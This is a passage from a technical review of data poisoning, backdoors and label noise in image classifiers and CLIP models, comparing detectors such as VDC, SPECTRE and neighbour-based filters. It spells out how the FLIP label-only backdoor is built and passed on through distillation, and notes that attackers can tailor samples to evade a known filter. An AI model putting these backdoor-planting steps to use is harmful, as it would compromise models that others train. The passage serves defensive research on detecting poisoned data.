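A rule that keeps the three images with the lowest losses retains the truck with the square and the truck labeled "automobile" but discards the ship in the fog. Discarding only the images with the lowest and highest losses removes one poisoned image and one noisy label but leaves one of each. Triggers that a network learns slowly and labels that are nearly right end up in the middle, among the hard clean images. To choose the two cut-offs, the developer would also have to know the poisoning rate and the noise rate. If training continues until the network memorises everything, all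 six losses approach zero.

Label noise might even make a backdoor easier to plant. In the simplified model of a trigger, the evidence $b$ from the square has to outweigh the evidence $a$ for the image's true class. With correct labels, $a$ can keep growing. With symmetric noise at rate $\rho$ and ten classes, a network that learns how often each label occurs stops at

$$a = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho/9},$$

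which is 4.4 at 10% noise and 2.6 at 40%. A weaker trigger should then be enough. If the mistakes also affect the poisoned images, however, some images with the square get other labels, which limits $b$ as well. This is only what the simple model predicts.

### Training on both kinds at once

There is much less evidence on hybrids than on either kind of dirty sample alone. Zhu and colleagues mainly compare detectors on their hybrid dataset, where those built for one kind of dirty sample do badly because both are present. They also trained new networks on the cleaned data, and report that cleaning with their own detector kept accuracy high and attack success low compared with the others. Because they cleaned the data before training, these results don't show whether any training method can withstand both kinds at once.

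The closest thing to such a test involves CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) added poisoned image-caption pairs to CC3M in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. CC3M comes from the web and already contains many bad captions, so each poisoned version is a hybrid dataset, although nobody knows its noise rate.

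The table compares ordinary training with three defenses against poison. RoCLIP and SafeCLIP both add a training objective that works on images or texts separately, and SafeCLIP also divides the data into a safe and a risky part and trains differently on each. The last method removes the 10% of pairs whose images are the strongest outliers according to a first model, then trains a new model in the ordinary way. Each cell gives accuracy on ImageNet, followed by attack success. The accuracies are low because the models had to choose among 1,000 classes after training on only 2.3 million pairs.

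| Training method | Small patch | Faint cartoon | One chosen image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.0% / 100.0% | 16.8% / 75.9% | 16.8% / 100.0% |
| RoCLIP | 12.8% / 0.1% | 12.2% / 51.4% | 15.2% / 100.0% |
| SafeCLIP | 17.2% / 0.0% | 17.6% / 53.6% | 17.2% / 100.0% |
| Remove 10%, then retrain | 16.2% / 0.0% | 15.8% / 0.6% | 16.3% / 0.0% |

Both resistant methods stop the patch attack, but the faint cartoon attack still works about half the time, and neither method has any effect on the attack on one chosen image. Removing outliers and retraining stops the patch attack and almost completely stops the other two.

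Huang and colleagues think that removing a tenth of the data lowers accuracy so little because many of the removed pairs were noisy. That may be true, but removing a random tenth might have lowered it just as little. Without that comparison, the accuracies are weak evidence that the filter removes noisy pairs as well as poisoned ones.

These models also didn't show the pattern of opposite losses. With the small patch in 0.01% of the pairs, a poisoned pair had a lower loss than a clean one in only 28% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. For the other attacks on the same type of network, the figure was between 47% and 64%. Huang and colleagues point out that a CLIP model's loss on a pair depends partly on which other pairs are in the same batch, which adds noise. The evidence that poisoned samples have unusually low losses therefore comes from ordinary classifiers and isn't a reliable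 guide for image-text models.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of combining poison and noise. Doing so would require four versions of one dataset (clean, noisy, poisoned, and both), each with known rates of poison and noise. It would also require several kinds of label noise, since mislabeling an image as a similar-looking class probably interacts with a trigger differently from assigning it a random wrong label.

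### A backdoor made of wrong labels

With FLIP, a label-only attack by Jha and colleagues, a network can learn to respond to a trigger that appears in none of its training images. The attack works because training on a well-chosen set of ordinary images with wrong labels can push the network's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on images with the trigger.

Suppose the attacker wants trucks with a faint wave pattern to pass as deer. The attacker finds the labels in three steps:

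1. Train "expert" networks on a conventionally poisoned copy of the dataset, which includes trucks with the wave pattern and the label "deer". Save each expert's parameters at regular intervals.
2. Start from saved parameters $\theta_k$ and take one training step on a batch with poisoned images, which leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. Go back to $\theta_k$ and take a step on the same batch without the trigger and with adjustable labels, which leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. Then adjust the labels to reduce
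$$\frac{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1} \rVert^2}{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \theta_k \rVert^2}.$$
Repeat this from many saved points.
3. The adjusted labels are mixtures, such as 60% "deer" and 40% "truck", which an ordinary dataset can't contain. For each image, compare the score of the best wrong label with the score of the true one. Flip the labels of the images where the wrong label is furthest ahead.

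If the fraction in step 2 were zero at every step, a network trained on clean images with these labels would be identical to the expert, including its backdoor. In practice the match is only approximate, but it doesn't need to be exact. The attacker then supplies the flipped labels, and the victim trains a new network on unaltered images.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-32, a small standard network. With 1,500 flipped labels, 3% of the dataset, the model classified 99.7% of test trucks with the wave pattern as deer. Clean accuracy fell from 92.57% to 89.47%. Jha and colleagues had reported 99.8% attack success and 89.87% accuracy.

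For trucks and deer, Dey and Islam used the labels that Jha and colleagues had released, so this result confirms that those labels work but doesn't show that others can produce equally good ones. However, they also generated their own labels for three other pairs of classes, and attack success was between 94.4% and 99.4%. With a second trigger, a black-and-white patch, attack success was only 32.4%, compared with the published 99.9%. This may be because they put the patch in one corner of the image, while the original attack used all four corners so that random cropping during training wouldn't remove it.

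The attack has several weaknesses. Both studies' main results count only images from one source class. In the original study, though, the attack still succeeded 95.6% of the time when the trigger had to work on images from any class except the target. A trigger of three altered pixels succeeded only 29.9% of the time. With 1,500 flips and the wave pattern, the success rate fell to 69.5% on VGG-19, another standard network, and to 40.2% on a large pretrained network whose last layer the victim retrained.

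Attackers also need to see the images. When they had only 20% of the dataset, their success rate was 21.8%, and they needed 60% of the dataset to raise it above 90%. Unless the images are already public, this should make the attack harder for colluding crowd workers, who may see only the images in their own tasks. A basic version of the attack takes just under an hour to compute on one graphics processor.

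The same trick works when a model supplies the labels. In *distillation*, a developer trains a new "student" network to copy the answers of an existing "teacher". Because the student trains only on clean images, ordinary distillation doesn't pass on a teacher's backdoor, even one that works 99.9% of the time. In Jha and colleagues' test, the trigger fooled the student 0.2% of the time after ordinary distillation and 98.7% of the time when they chose the mixed labels with their own method.

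### The same number of random flips

Most datasets contain more than 3% wrong labels by accident. Jha and colleagues partly tested whether such accidental errors could have the same effect. They relabelled randomly chosen truck images as "deer", which is asymmetric noise with all the errors in one pair of classes.

| Labels flipped | Clean accuracy, FLIP | Attack success, FLIP | Clean accuracy, random trucks | Attack success, random trucks |
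|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 91.73% | 87.2% | 91.71% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 90.68% | 99.4% | 90.95% | 16.2% |
| 1,500 | 89.87% | 99.8% | 90.04% | 23.0% |

Clean accuracy is almost the same in both cases, so it can't show which labels contain the backdoor.

The 23% attack success for random flips probably doesn't indicate even a weak backdoor. Random flips train the network to confuse trucks with deer, and the wave pattern seems to add nothing. Trucks make up a tenth of the test images, so if the network classified 23% of ordinary trucks as deer, without any trigger, clean accuracy would fall by 2.3 points. It did fall by that much, from 92.38% to 90.04%. The other rows fit about as well. When the experimenters relabeled all 5,000 trucks, attack success was 94.9% and accuracy fell by 9.4 points, as one would expect if the network classified nearly every truck as a deer.

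For FLIP, by contrast, the same arithmetic shows that the trigger must cause most of the misclassifications of trucks with the wave pattern. In the reproduction, accuracy fell by 3.1 points. Even if all the additional mistakes were on trucks, they would account for about 31% of trucks, but the model classified 99.7% of trucks with the wave pattern as deer.

Why FLIP's chosen images work is less clear. Their usefulness apparently depends on how a network that has learned the trigger represents them, which nobody can see by looking at the pictures. When Jha and colleagues instead flipped the labels of the 1,500 images whose pixels best matched the trigger's wave pattern, success was only 32.0%. When FLIP chose images using untrained experts with random parameters, it was 22.4%, about the same as for random flips.

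Symmetric noise at the same rate would resemble a backdoor even less. It would spread the 1,500 errors over 90 ordered pairs of classes, so only about 17 trucks would be labeled "deer".

### Flips and honest mistakes

An auditor who has only the images and labels can't tell FLIP from honest mistakes by examining a single image and its label, because a truck labeled "deer" fits the formula for a noisy label whether the person who labeled it was careless or malicious.

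The 1,500 flips together are more revealing. Dey and Islam counted 1,297 flips on images of trucks and 1,209 flips to "deer". At least

$$1{,}297 + 1{,}209 - 1{,}500 = 1{,}006$$

trucks therefore have the label "deer", a fifth of all the trucks in the training set. Anyone who looked through 100 random images labeled "deer" would find about 19 that show something else, mostly trucks. People don't make that mistake a thousand times. (A bug in the labelling software could, so even this isn't proof of an attack.)

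Dogs labeled "cat" are much less conspicuous than trucks labeled "deer". A network trained on correct labels almost never mistakes a truck for a deer, but it classified 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats. When Dey and Islam attacked the dog-cat pair, at least 1,415 of the flipped labels were on dogs labeled "cat". An auditor would notice the bad labels but could easily blame tiny images and careless annotators.

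An auditor could also have new workers relabel the suspicious images. Honest mistakes tend to fall on confusing pictures, so some of the new workers should repeat them. If all the new workers label a picture "truck" and its label in the dataset is "deer", ordinary confusion is an unlikely explanation. An attacker who flipped only the labels of confusing pictures would pass this test, though the backdoor might be weaker.

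The network's loss partly separates flipped labels from correct ones. The flipped label had the higher loss in 89% of comparisons for trucks and deer and in 76% for dogs and cats. In this respect FLIP's samples resemble noisy labels more than images with a trigger, so a small-loss rule would remove some of them. It would remove them because their labels are wrong, without identifying them as part of an attack.

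To confirm a backdoor, an auditor has to train a network and test it with the trigger, which only the attacker knows. Auditors can therefore often establish that the labels contain serious errors, but seldom that someone planted a backdoor.

### A birthday cake nobody planted

Huang and colleagues also searched CC3M without adding poison. They trained a CLIP model on it and ranked the images by how isolated they were in the model's feature space. Two kinds of image stood out when they looked through the top of the list.

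The first was a group of 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes, all with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". They make up about 0.03% of the pairs in the dataset. Carlini and Terzis needed only 300 poisoned pairs to plant a backdoor in a model trained on a dataset of about this size, so 798 nearly identical pairs could plausibly have a similar effect.

To test this, Huang and colleagues searched for a blended trigger, weighted separately at each pixel, that would make the model match any image with the cake caption. The search favours patterns that match the caption and cover little of the image. The resulting pattern worked on 92.38% of ImageNet test images. On a public OpenCLIP model, a pattern found in the same way worked on 98.92%.

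A search like this can find a pattern that fools a model that has no backdoor. As a check, Huang and colleagues ran it twice for the caption "a photo of great white shark", and the resulting patterns worked on only 45.37% and 13.09% of images. This supports the idea that the cake is special, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the cake search started from a picture of one of the cakes and the shark searches started from random pixels. Even a model without a backdoor may reasonably classify a photo as "birthday cake" when a cake is pasted over it. A better check would start from a photo of a shark and use several objects that appear often in CC3M but in varied pictures.

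The evidence about the public model is also incomplete, because that model was trained on CC12M, a larger relative of CC3M, and the count of 798 applies only to CC3M. The accidental backdoor is therefore plausible, but less certain than it seems from the two high percentages.

The second kind of image was a placeholder with the message that the picture is no longer available. A dead link that returns an error does little harm, because the download software skips the pair. If the website returns a placeholder instead, the software saves it with the old caption, and the model learns from a grey box captioned, for example, as a beach at sunset.

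Neither the cakes nor the placeholders fit the definitions by Zhu and colleagues. Judging from the caption, the cake pictures are unaltered and correctly described, so each pair is clean and unusual only in how often it recurs. The definitions also leave out images replaced by accident, such as the placeholders.

Placeholders are also unlikely to act as triggers when they appear with thousands of unrelated captions, because the grey box is then not tied to any one subject. If they all came from one shop that sold only shoes, a model might well learn to associate the grey box with shoes, making the placeholder an accidental trigger too.

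### Form, effect or intent

These cases show that "poison" can refer to the form of a sample, its effect on the network or the intent behind it, and the three don't always coincide.

Classifying dirty data by form has the advantage that anyone with the dataset can do it, at least in principle. They can check whether a label fits its image, or compare an image with an earlier copy, without knowing who made the dataset or what anyone will train on it. The drawback is that this puts FLIP in the same category as a tired worker's mistakes. A developer who knows that networks tolerate 3% of random errors might leave 3% of the labels wrong, even though some sets of 1,500 wrong labels plant a backdoor in a network trained on them.

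People who use the model care about the effect of bad data. A definition based on effect would put FLIP with BadNets, where it seems to belong, and would include the birthday cakes if the finding holds up. But a sample's effect depends on the other samples and on the network. Flipping one truck's label does almost nothing, flipping 150 labels gives the attacker a 12.4% success rate, and flipping 1,500 gives 99.8%. The same 1,500 labels can work on one network and mostly fail on another, so whether a sample counts as poisoned would depend on a network that the victim may not have chosen yet.

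Intent matters because it helps predict what else is wrong with the data. An attacker who has flipped some labels may have flipped others, and may change tactics once a defence becomes known, whereas errors from a bad search engine won't adapt to the defence. Intent also determines whether to ban a worker or rewrite the labelling instructions. But it can rarely be inferred from the data, and it is a poor guide to harm, since deliberate attacks can fail and accidental errors can do damage.

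Form seems the best basis for classifying individual samples, because it is the only one of the three that doesn't require evidence of intent or a trained network. "Backdoor" is more useful as a name for an effect, which one can measure on a trained model regardless of its cause. On this view, a truck that FLIP labels "deer" is a mislabeled sample, and the network trained on 1,500 such labels has a backdoor. Calling the people responsible attackers requires evidence from outside the dataset, such as records of who labeled what.

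## Can checking image against label find every dirty sample?

Zhu and colleagues claim that dirty samples of every kind have one thing in common, an image that contradicts its label, and that a detector can find them all by comparing the two. As a way to clean a dataset, this rests on three premises:

1. Every dirty sample has an image-label mismatch.
2. A judge that doesn't depend on the suspect labels can see the mismatch.
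3. Deleting the flagged samples repairs the model.

### How the detector works

The detector, VDC, turns the comparison into a short quiz. GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, writes several yes-or-no questions for each class, chosen so that the answer should be "yes" if the label is right. The software adds two general requests, such as one for a brief description of the picture. InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images, responds to all of them. A "yes" to a specific question counts as fitting the label. For the descriptions, GPT-3.5-turbo decides whether the description and the label refer to the same object. The image's score is

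$$s = \frac{\text{number of answers that fit the label}}{\text{number of questions}},$$

and VDC flags the image if $s$ is below 0.5.

For ImageNet's class "cock", the six specific questions are whether the object is a cock, is a type of poultry, is common on farms or in rural areas, has a comb on its head, is known for crowing, and has sharp spurs on its legs. Suppose an attacker adds a white square to a photo of a goldfinch and changes the label to "cock". InstructBLIP might answer "yes" to the question about farms and rural areas, but it should answer "no" to the other five. A description such as "a small yellow bird on a branch" doesn't fit the label either, so the image also fails both general requests. The score is then 1/8, and VDC flags the image. The white square doesn't affect this result unless it hides the bird.

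Suppose a careless worker labels a hen "cock". A hen is poultry, lives on farms and has a comb, and GPT-3.5-turbo may well accept "a chicken standing in a yard" as a description of a cock, so the wrong label passes with a score of 5/8. I made up these answers, but the weakness is real, because most of the questions don't separate cocks from hens. Zhu and colleagues seem to have noticed the problem, because for their test on ten dog breeds they prompted GPT-3.5-turbo to write questions that distinguish the breeds.

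VDC did very well in their tests. The poisoning rows below are averages over six attacks, and the noise rows use 40% asymmetric noise.

| Dataset | Dirty samples | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9% poisoned | 99.91% | 2.75% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 9.9% poisoned | 99.94% | 1.55% |
| Ten dog breeds | 9% poisoned | 98.68% | 4.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% noisy labels | 99.60% | 2.62% |
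| 100 ImageNet classes | 40% noisy labels | 92.34% | 1.55% |
| Ten dog breeds | 40% noisy labels | 91.97% | 7.90% |

Both models date from 2023, and later ones answer questions about pictures much better, so these figures are a poor guide to how well the method could work now. The choice of judge also affects the results. When the team replaced the quiz with a single similarity score from CLIP, the true positive rate fell to between 28% and 52% on the poisoned CIFAR-10 datasets and to between 4% and 13% on the dog breeds. A different cut-off for the score might have caught more dirty samples, but with more false alarms.

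### Dirty samples without a mismatch

As Zhu and colleagues concede, a clean-label poisoned image matches its label, so comparing the two does not reveal the poisoning. An airplane image poisoned with faint stripes and labeled "airplane" should score 6/6 on VDC's questions for CIFAR-10, and even a perfect vision-language model would pass it.

The mismatch is also hard to define for an image with several valid labels. VDC's questions usually refer to "the object in the image", as if there were only one. If a photo of a desk has the label "mouse", the score depends on whether InstructBLIP's answers describe the mouse, the keyboard or the printer. Even careful human relabellings of ImageNet differ on whether the original label is right for 14% of images, so for many images nobody can say for certain whether VDC's result is correct.

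Other detectors look for poison without checking whether the label fits the image. They examine the features of a network trained on the suspect dataset, one class at a time, and flag images that differ from the rest of their class.

- *Spectral signatures* finds the direction $v$ in which the features of a class vary most. If $f_i$ is the feature vector of image $i$ and $\mu$ the class average, the image's score is $(v \cdot (f_i - \mu))^2$. Images with a trigger often lie far out in this direction.
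- *SPECTRE* follows the same idea, but first estimates the centre and spread of the class in a way that a minority of outliers can hardly influence.
- *Activation clustering* splits each class into two groups of similar images. A small, separate group is suspicious.

All three methods work best when the poisoned images are a small minority in their class. On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE's true positive rate averaged 98.11% when about 8% of the images labeled "airplane" were poisoned. When 47% were poisoned, the average fell to 77.20%, with a low of 8.16% for the SIG attack. Zhu and colleagues rightly present this variation as a weakness of SPECTRE, but few attackers would poison half a class when far fewer images are enough.

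For image-text models, Huang and colleagues, who found the birthday cakes in CC3M, also look for outliers, but without dividing the data into classes. One of their measures compares how isolated an image is with how isolated its neighbours are. If $d_k(q)$ is the distance from image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in feature space, and $N_k(q)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours, the score is

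$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}.$$

If $d_k(q)$ is 0.6 and the same distance is 0.2 for each neighbour, the score is 3. An ordinary image scores about 1. The formula doesn't include the caption, so a matching caption doesn't hide a poisoned image. Cleaning a million-scale dataset such as CC3M takes less than 15 minutes on four powerful graphics processors.

One can also turn the task around and look for samples that are safe to keep. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, use the fact that networks quickly become certain about poisoned images. At each pass over the data, they compute the entropy of the network's prediction for every image,

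$$H(x) = -\sum_c p_c(x) \log p_c(x),$$

where $p_c(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$. Entropy is high when the network is unsure. They rescale these values to lie between 0 and 1, average them over many passes, and train a new network on only the images with a high average. This subset can leave out many clean images, as long as it contains enough to learn from and almost no poison. They also add a step that makes the network partly unlearn the uncertain images, because entropy alone didn't separate out subtler triggers such as warping.

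Zhao and Wressnegger report that this method stopped every attack they tried with little loss of accuracy. But it seems a poor choice for a hybrid dataset, because a network's predictions are also uncertain for many mislabeled images, and the selected subset would probably contain a higher proportion of them than the full dataset.

### Judges that have learned the suspect labels

A simple way to test whether a label fits is to look at similar images. The *neighbour test* finds the $k$ images whose features are closest to those of image $i$ and computes the share that have a different label:

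$$d(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \mathbf{1}[\tilde{y}_j \neq \tilde{y}_i].$$

If 18 of a picture's 20 nearest neighbours are labeled "dog" and the picture is labeled "cat", its score is 0.9.

*Confident learning*, a standard method for finding label errors, uses a classifier's predicted probabilities. For each class, it sets a threshold equal to the average probability that the classifier gives to the class on images with that label. If an image labeled "cat" has a predicted probability of "dog" above the threshold for "dog", the method counts it as a likely dog.

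Both methods need features or predictions from a network, and the obvious choice is one trained on the dataset being checked. Dey and Islam tested how much this choice hurts detection. They used the dog→cat version of FLIP, the label-only backdoor, with 1,500 flipped labels in CIFAR-10. They ran the same neighbour test on the same labels and changed only the network that supplied the features.

They measured the result with *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen dirty sample gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

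| Source of the features | AUROC of the neighbour test |
|---|---|
| ResNet-32 trained on the flipped labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, which never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| ResNet-32 trained on the correct labels | 0.995 |

Dey and Islam used DINOv2, a public network that learned from unlabeled pictures, without training it further. The neighbour test worked on DINOv2's features but was almost useless on the poisoned network's own. To fit the flipped labels, the poisoned network had learned to place the relabeled dogs among the cats, so their labels matched their neighbours' labels.

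In the last row, the same network trained on correct labels gave the best result of all, which rules out another explanation, that a small ResNet has poor features for this purpose. Training on correct labels isn't a usable defense, because anyone who has them has no need to look for wrong ones.

This supports the second premise for judges that compare an image with its label. For detectors that ignore the label, Dey and Islam found the opposite. Within the images labeled "cat", activation clustering had an AUROC of 0.903 on the poisoned network's features but 0.122 on DINOv2's. The method looks for a separate group of images, which forms only in the features of a network that has learned the backdoor. DINOv2 has not learned the trigger, so nothing in its training would lead it to separate the flipped images from the rest.

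A developer who suspects both mislabeled images and clean-label poison may therefore need one network trained without the labels, to check them against the images, and another trained with the labels, so that any hidden trigger shows up in its features.

A judge that is independent of the labels can still fail on kinds of images it represents poorly. DINOv2 represents CIFAR-10 images well, since classifying them by their nearest neighbours in its feature space is correct 96.3% of the time. Dey and Islam point out that it might do much worse on medical scans or satellite images. Their experiment also covers only one dataset, one network architecture and one working trigger.

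Computing time is less of an obstacle. Computing DINOv2's features for all 50,000 images took about 8% as long as training the ResNet once, and the features can be reused for any number of tests. SPECTRE and the other methods that search a poisoned network require a full training run first to produce that network.

### Vision-language models as judges

VDC's judges are also independent of the dataset's labels, and they have much broader knowledge of the world than a small classifier. But Zhu and colleagues tested them on artificial errors. Even their asymmetric noise just moves a label to the next class on the list, so in CIFAR-10 frogs are labeled as horses and ships as trucks. Most real label errors in ImageNet are harder to see, since human workers missed them.

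Guo tested two 2026 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on real errors, counting an image as mislabeled only if both models rejected its label. In a random sample of 292 ImageNet validation images, about 32 labels are wrong according to ReImageNet, the recent human relabelling. Both models rejected about 22 labels, of which 15 are also wrong according to ReImageNet. That is a true positive rate of 47% and, by my calculation, a false positive rate of 2.7%.

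The false positive rate is almost the same as VDC's on CIFAR-10, but the true positive rate is less than half as high. The two tests differ in other ways, and requiring both models to agree lowers both rates. But these models are much newer than VDC's, so the gap most likely exists because real errors are harder to detect than random or shifted labels.

Some of the missed errors may reflect disagreement among human judges rather than mistakes by the models. ReaL, the older human relabelling, catches 56% of the labels that are wrong under ReImageNet on the same 292 images. Only 36% of the labels that ReaL rejects are also wrong under ReImageNet, compared with 68% for the two models. By this standard, the models agree with ReImageNet's human judges about as well as ReaL's judges do.

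The models did much worse on ImageNet-A, a test set of photos that a classifier had misclassified. They rejected 4.0% of the labels in a sample of 600 images. A human annotator, who didn't see the models' answers, checked 200 images, reached a verdict on 140 and found 14 of those (10%) mislabeled. The two models had caught only one of the 14.

One annotator is a weak basis for comparison. With 14 errors among 140 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5% to 16%, and depending on the 60 images left undecided, the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. But on other images with known answers, the annotator missed four of 14 wrong labels and rejected no correct ones, so 10% is more likely too low than too high. Guo tried to correct the models' 4.0% using their error rates on ImageNet, but the result, between 0% and 3%, was even further from the annotator's 10%. Evidently, a judge's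 error rates on one set of images can't be assumed to hold for another.

The two models looked better on a more strictly selected set of images. Among ImageNet images for which none of eight classifiers predicted the given label, half the labels are wrong, and the two models found 66% of these errors. They may not find as large a share in an ordinary dataset, because errors selected this way may be the most obvious ones.

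### A judge trained on generated pictures

Generative models can also supply training data for a model that checks labels. In *MISF*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have ChatGPT write ten descriptions of each class and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draw 50 pictures for each description. They train a first classifier on these 500 pictures per class and a small set of real images that somebody has checked, without using the suspect labels.

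The classifier then goes through the real dataset and keeps an image only if it predicts the recorded label and is reasonably sure. The measure of certainty is *Gini impurity*,

$$1 - \sum_c p_c^2,$$

which has to be below 0.5. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for two classes, the impurity is 0.42, and the image can stay. With 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three classes, it is 0.62, and the image has to wait, even if the most likely class matches its label. The classifier trains on the images that it has kept and goes through the dataset again. This repeats until more than half of the kept images have become less certain since the previous round. Everything that the classifier hasn't kept by then counts as dirty.

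Chen and colleagues tested the method on satellite images of 45 kinds of scene and on photos of 37 pet breeds. With 40% asymmetric noise, it found 98% of the wrong labels on both datasets and flagged about 5% of the clean images. With 10% of the images poisoned, it found more than 99% of the poisoned images and flagged about 4% of the clean ones. The result on satellite images is encouraging, because a model trained on ordinary web photos might judge them poorly.

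The comparison with other methods is less convincing. BLIP, a vision-language model used as a baseline, flagged almost exactly half of the clean images in every test, whether they showed farmland or cats. Its accuracy would probably differ between such different tasks, so the result may reflect a fault in the setup and isn't good evidence that vision-language models are bad at checking images against labels.

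The method also becomes less independent of the dataset's labels as it goes on, because each new round of training uses them. An early mistake that the classifier accepts with confidence stays in the training data and may lead it to accept similar ones. Since the method keeps only images whose predicted class matches the label, it offers no protection against dirty images with correct labels. Chen and colleagues name faults that leave the label unchanged as an open problem.

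### Whether deletion repairs the model

Most studies of detectors report only detection rates. Dey and Islam also deleted the flagged images and retrained the network each time. Their best filter compares each image's DINOv2 features with the average for every class, calculated without the least typical fifth of that class. An image is suspicious if its features are much closer to another class's average than to the average for its own label. They compared this *class-average test* with SPECTRE, the defense that the FLIP paper recommends. The figures are averages of three training runs.

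| Attack | Filter | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck→deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck→deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck→deer | Class-average test | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog→cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog→cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog→cat | Class-average test | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

For trucks and deer, deletion repaired the model almost completely. Clean accuracy came within half a point of the 92.6% that a network reaches with correct labels. For dogs and cats, a quarter of the attack remained. Around six points of that come from ordinary confusion between dogs and cats, but most of it comes from the backdoor.

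SPECTRE deletes a fifth of every class, including thousands of clean images. To catch 90% of the flipped labels in the truck→deer attack, it had to delete 8,555 clean images, while the class-average test deleted only 69. SPECTRE would need to delete far fewer if the defender knew which class the attacker was targeting, but defenders normally don't.

The difference between the two attacks seems to depend on how similar the classes are. Dey and Islam counted 265 dogs that could be labelled "cat" and still pass the neighbour test, because at least half of their nearest neighbours in DINOv2's feature space are cats. No truck has mostly deer for neighbours, so an attacker cannot relabel one as "deer" without it standing out.

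This count can't predict how much of an attack will survive. On two other pairs of classes, the counts were 72 and 82, yet about 24% of triggered images still fooled the retrained network, about the same share as with the 265 dogs. The evidence that a count of zero means complete repair comes only from trucks and deer.

A higher detection score didn't always mean a better repair. The next table compares four filters on the dog→cat attack, each of which deleted 2,728 images. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average share of flagged samples that are dirty as the cut-off moves down the ranking. It gives more weight than AUROC to the top of the ranking.

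| Filter on DINOv2 features | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour test, using similarity | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| Neighbour test | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |
| Class-average test | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |

The filter with the lowest AUROC left the safest model. AUROC counts every comparison between a dirty and a clean sample, including the easy ones far down the list, while deletion affects only the top. With 48,500 clean images, an AUROC of 0.959 means that an average of

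$$(1 - 0.959) \times 48{,}500 \approx 2{,}000$$

clean images rank above each flipped one. That looks excellent as a score but is a serious problem if one can delete only 2,728 images. The class-average test has a slightly worse average because it ranks some flipped images very low, but it puts many more of them at the very top.

AUPRC is a better guide here, though not a reliable one. On truck→deer, the neighbour test and confident learning had similar AUPRC values, 0.614 and 0.584, yet attack success after retraining was 8.6% for one and 51.3% for the other. Attack success apparently depends on which flipped labels stay in the dataset as well as how many. Dey and Islam also count some much smaller gaps as reversals, such as 53.6% against 56.9% in the table. Results for the same filter can vary by two or three points between training runs, so those small gaps may be due to chance.

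The mismatch between detection and repair is even larger in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. On their 100-class version of ImageNet with 40% symmetric noise, SimiFeat-V, a neighbour-based detector, found 98.31% of the wrong labels. VDC found 94.79% but flagged fewer clean images. The published rates imply that SimiFeat-V left about 340 wrong labels among 28,700 images, and VDC about 1,040 among 30,600. Yet the retrained networks scored 37.8% after SimiFeat-V and 66.8% after VDC. Such small differences in the data can hardly explain a 29-point gap. Either the images VDC kept were much more useful, or the training runs differed in some way that the paper doesn't describe.

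Attackers who know which test a defender will use can alter samples so that they pass it. The filter that works best against attackers who don't know the test may therefore be the wrong choice against those who do.

A developer could also keep the images a detector flags and correct their labels, give them less weight in training, or train on them without their labels. Dey and Islam suggest trying these options next but tested none of them.

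### The hybrid results again

Zhu and colleagues use their hybrid version of CIFAR-10, with 4,500 poisoned images and 5,000 noisy labels, to argue that specialised detectors fail when both kinds of dirty sample are present. Their main example is SCAn, which looks for classes whose features seem to mix two groups. Its true positive rate fell from 95.46% on poison alone to 46.29% on the hybrid dataset, where VDC's was 99.41%.

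SCAn's sharp fall is mostly a result of how the rate was calculated. The denominator included all 9,500 dirty samples, so even a detector that found every poisoned sample and nothing else could score only 47.4%.

SCAn flagged about 4,400 dirty samples, close to the total number of poisoned ones. We can't tell from the true positive rate alone which kind they were, but some must have been noisy labels, because SCAn's rate for the SIG attack was 50.71%, higher than it could reach by flagging only poisoned samples.

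The retrained networks give a clearer answer.

| Filter | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.47% | 86.19% |
| SCAn | 4.26% | 85.72% |
| Confident learning | 96.92% | 86.69% |
| VDC | 2.03% | 92.24% |

SCAn stopped the attacks nearly as well as VDC did, but clean accuracy stayed low because SCAn left most of the noisy labels in place. It wasn't designed to find them. SCAn also used a set of images known to be clean, equal to 4% of the data, which VDC didn't need.

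Confident learning did worse at its own task of finding noisy labels. A perfect detector of noisy labels would score $5{,}000/9{,}500 = 52.6\%$. Confident learning scored 36.33%, so it found at most 69% of them, and it left the backdoor almost intact. It scored 85.05% without poison, but on a dataset with 40% noise instead of 10%, so the two scores are hard to compare.

VDC's result is still the best, and a single method that handles both problems is convenient. But Zhu and colleagues tested each rival only on its own, so these figures don't show that specialised detectors fail on hybrids when combined. The natural alternative would be to run SCAn to find poisoned samples and a good noise detector to find wrong labels, then delete whatever either one flags.

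### When dirty samples are rare

In these experiments, between 1% and 40% of the samples are dirty. Poisoning only 0.01% of the pairs may be enough to put a backdoor in an image-text model. In LAION-400M, which has about 400 million pairs, that would be about 40,000 poisoned images.

Suppose VDC worked as well on this collection as it did on CIFAR-10, with a true positive rate of 99.91% and a false positive rate of 2.75%. It would flag nearly all of the 40,000 poisoned images. It would also flag

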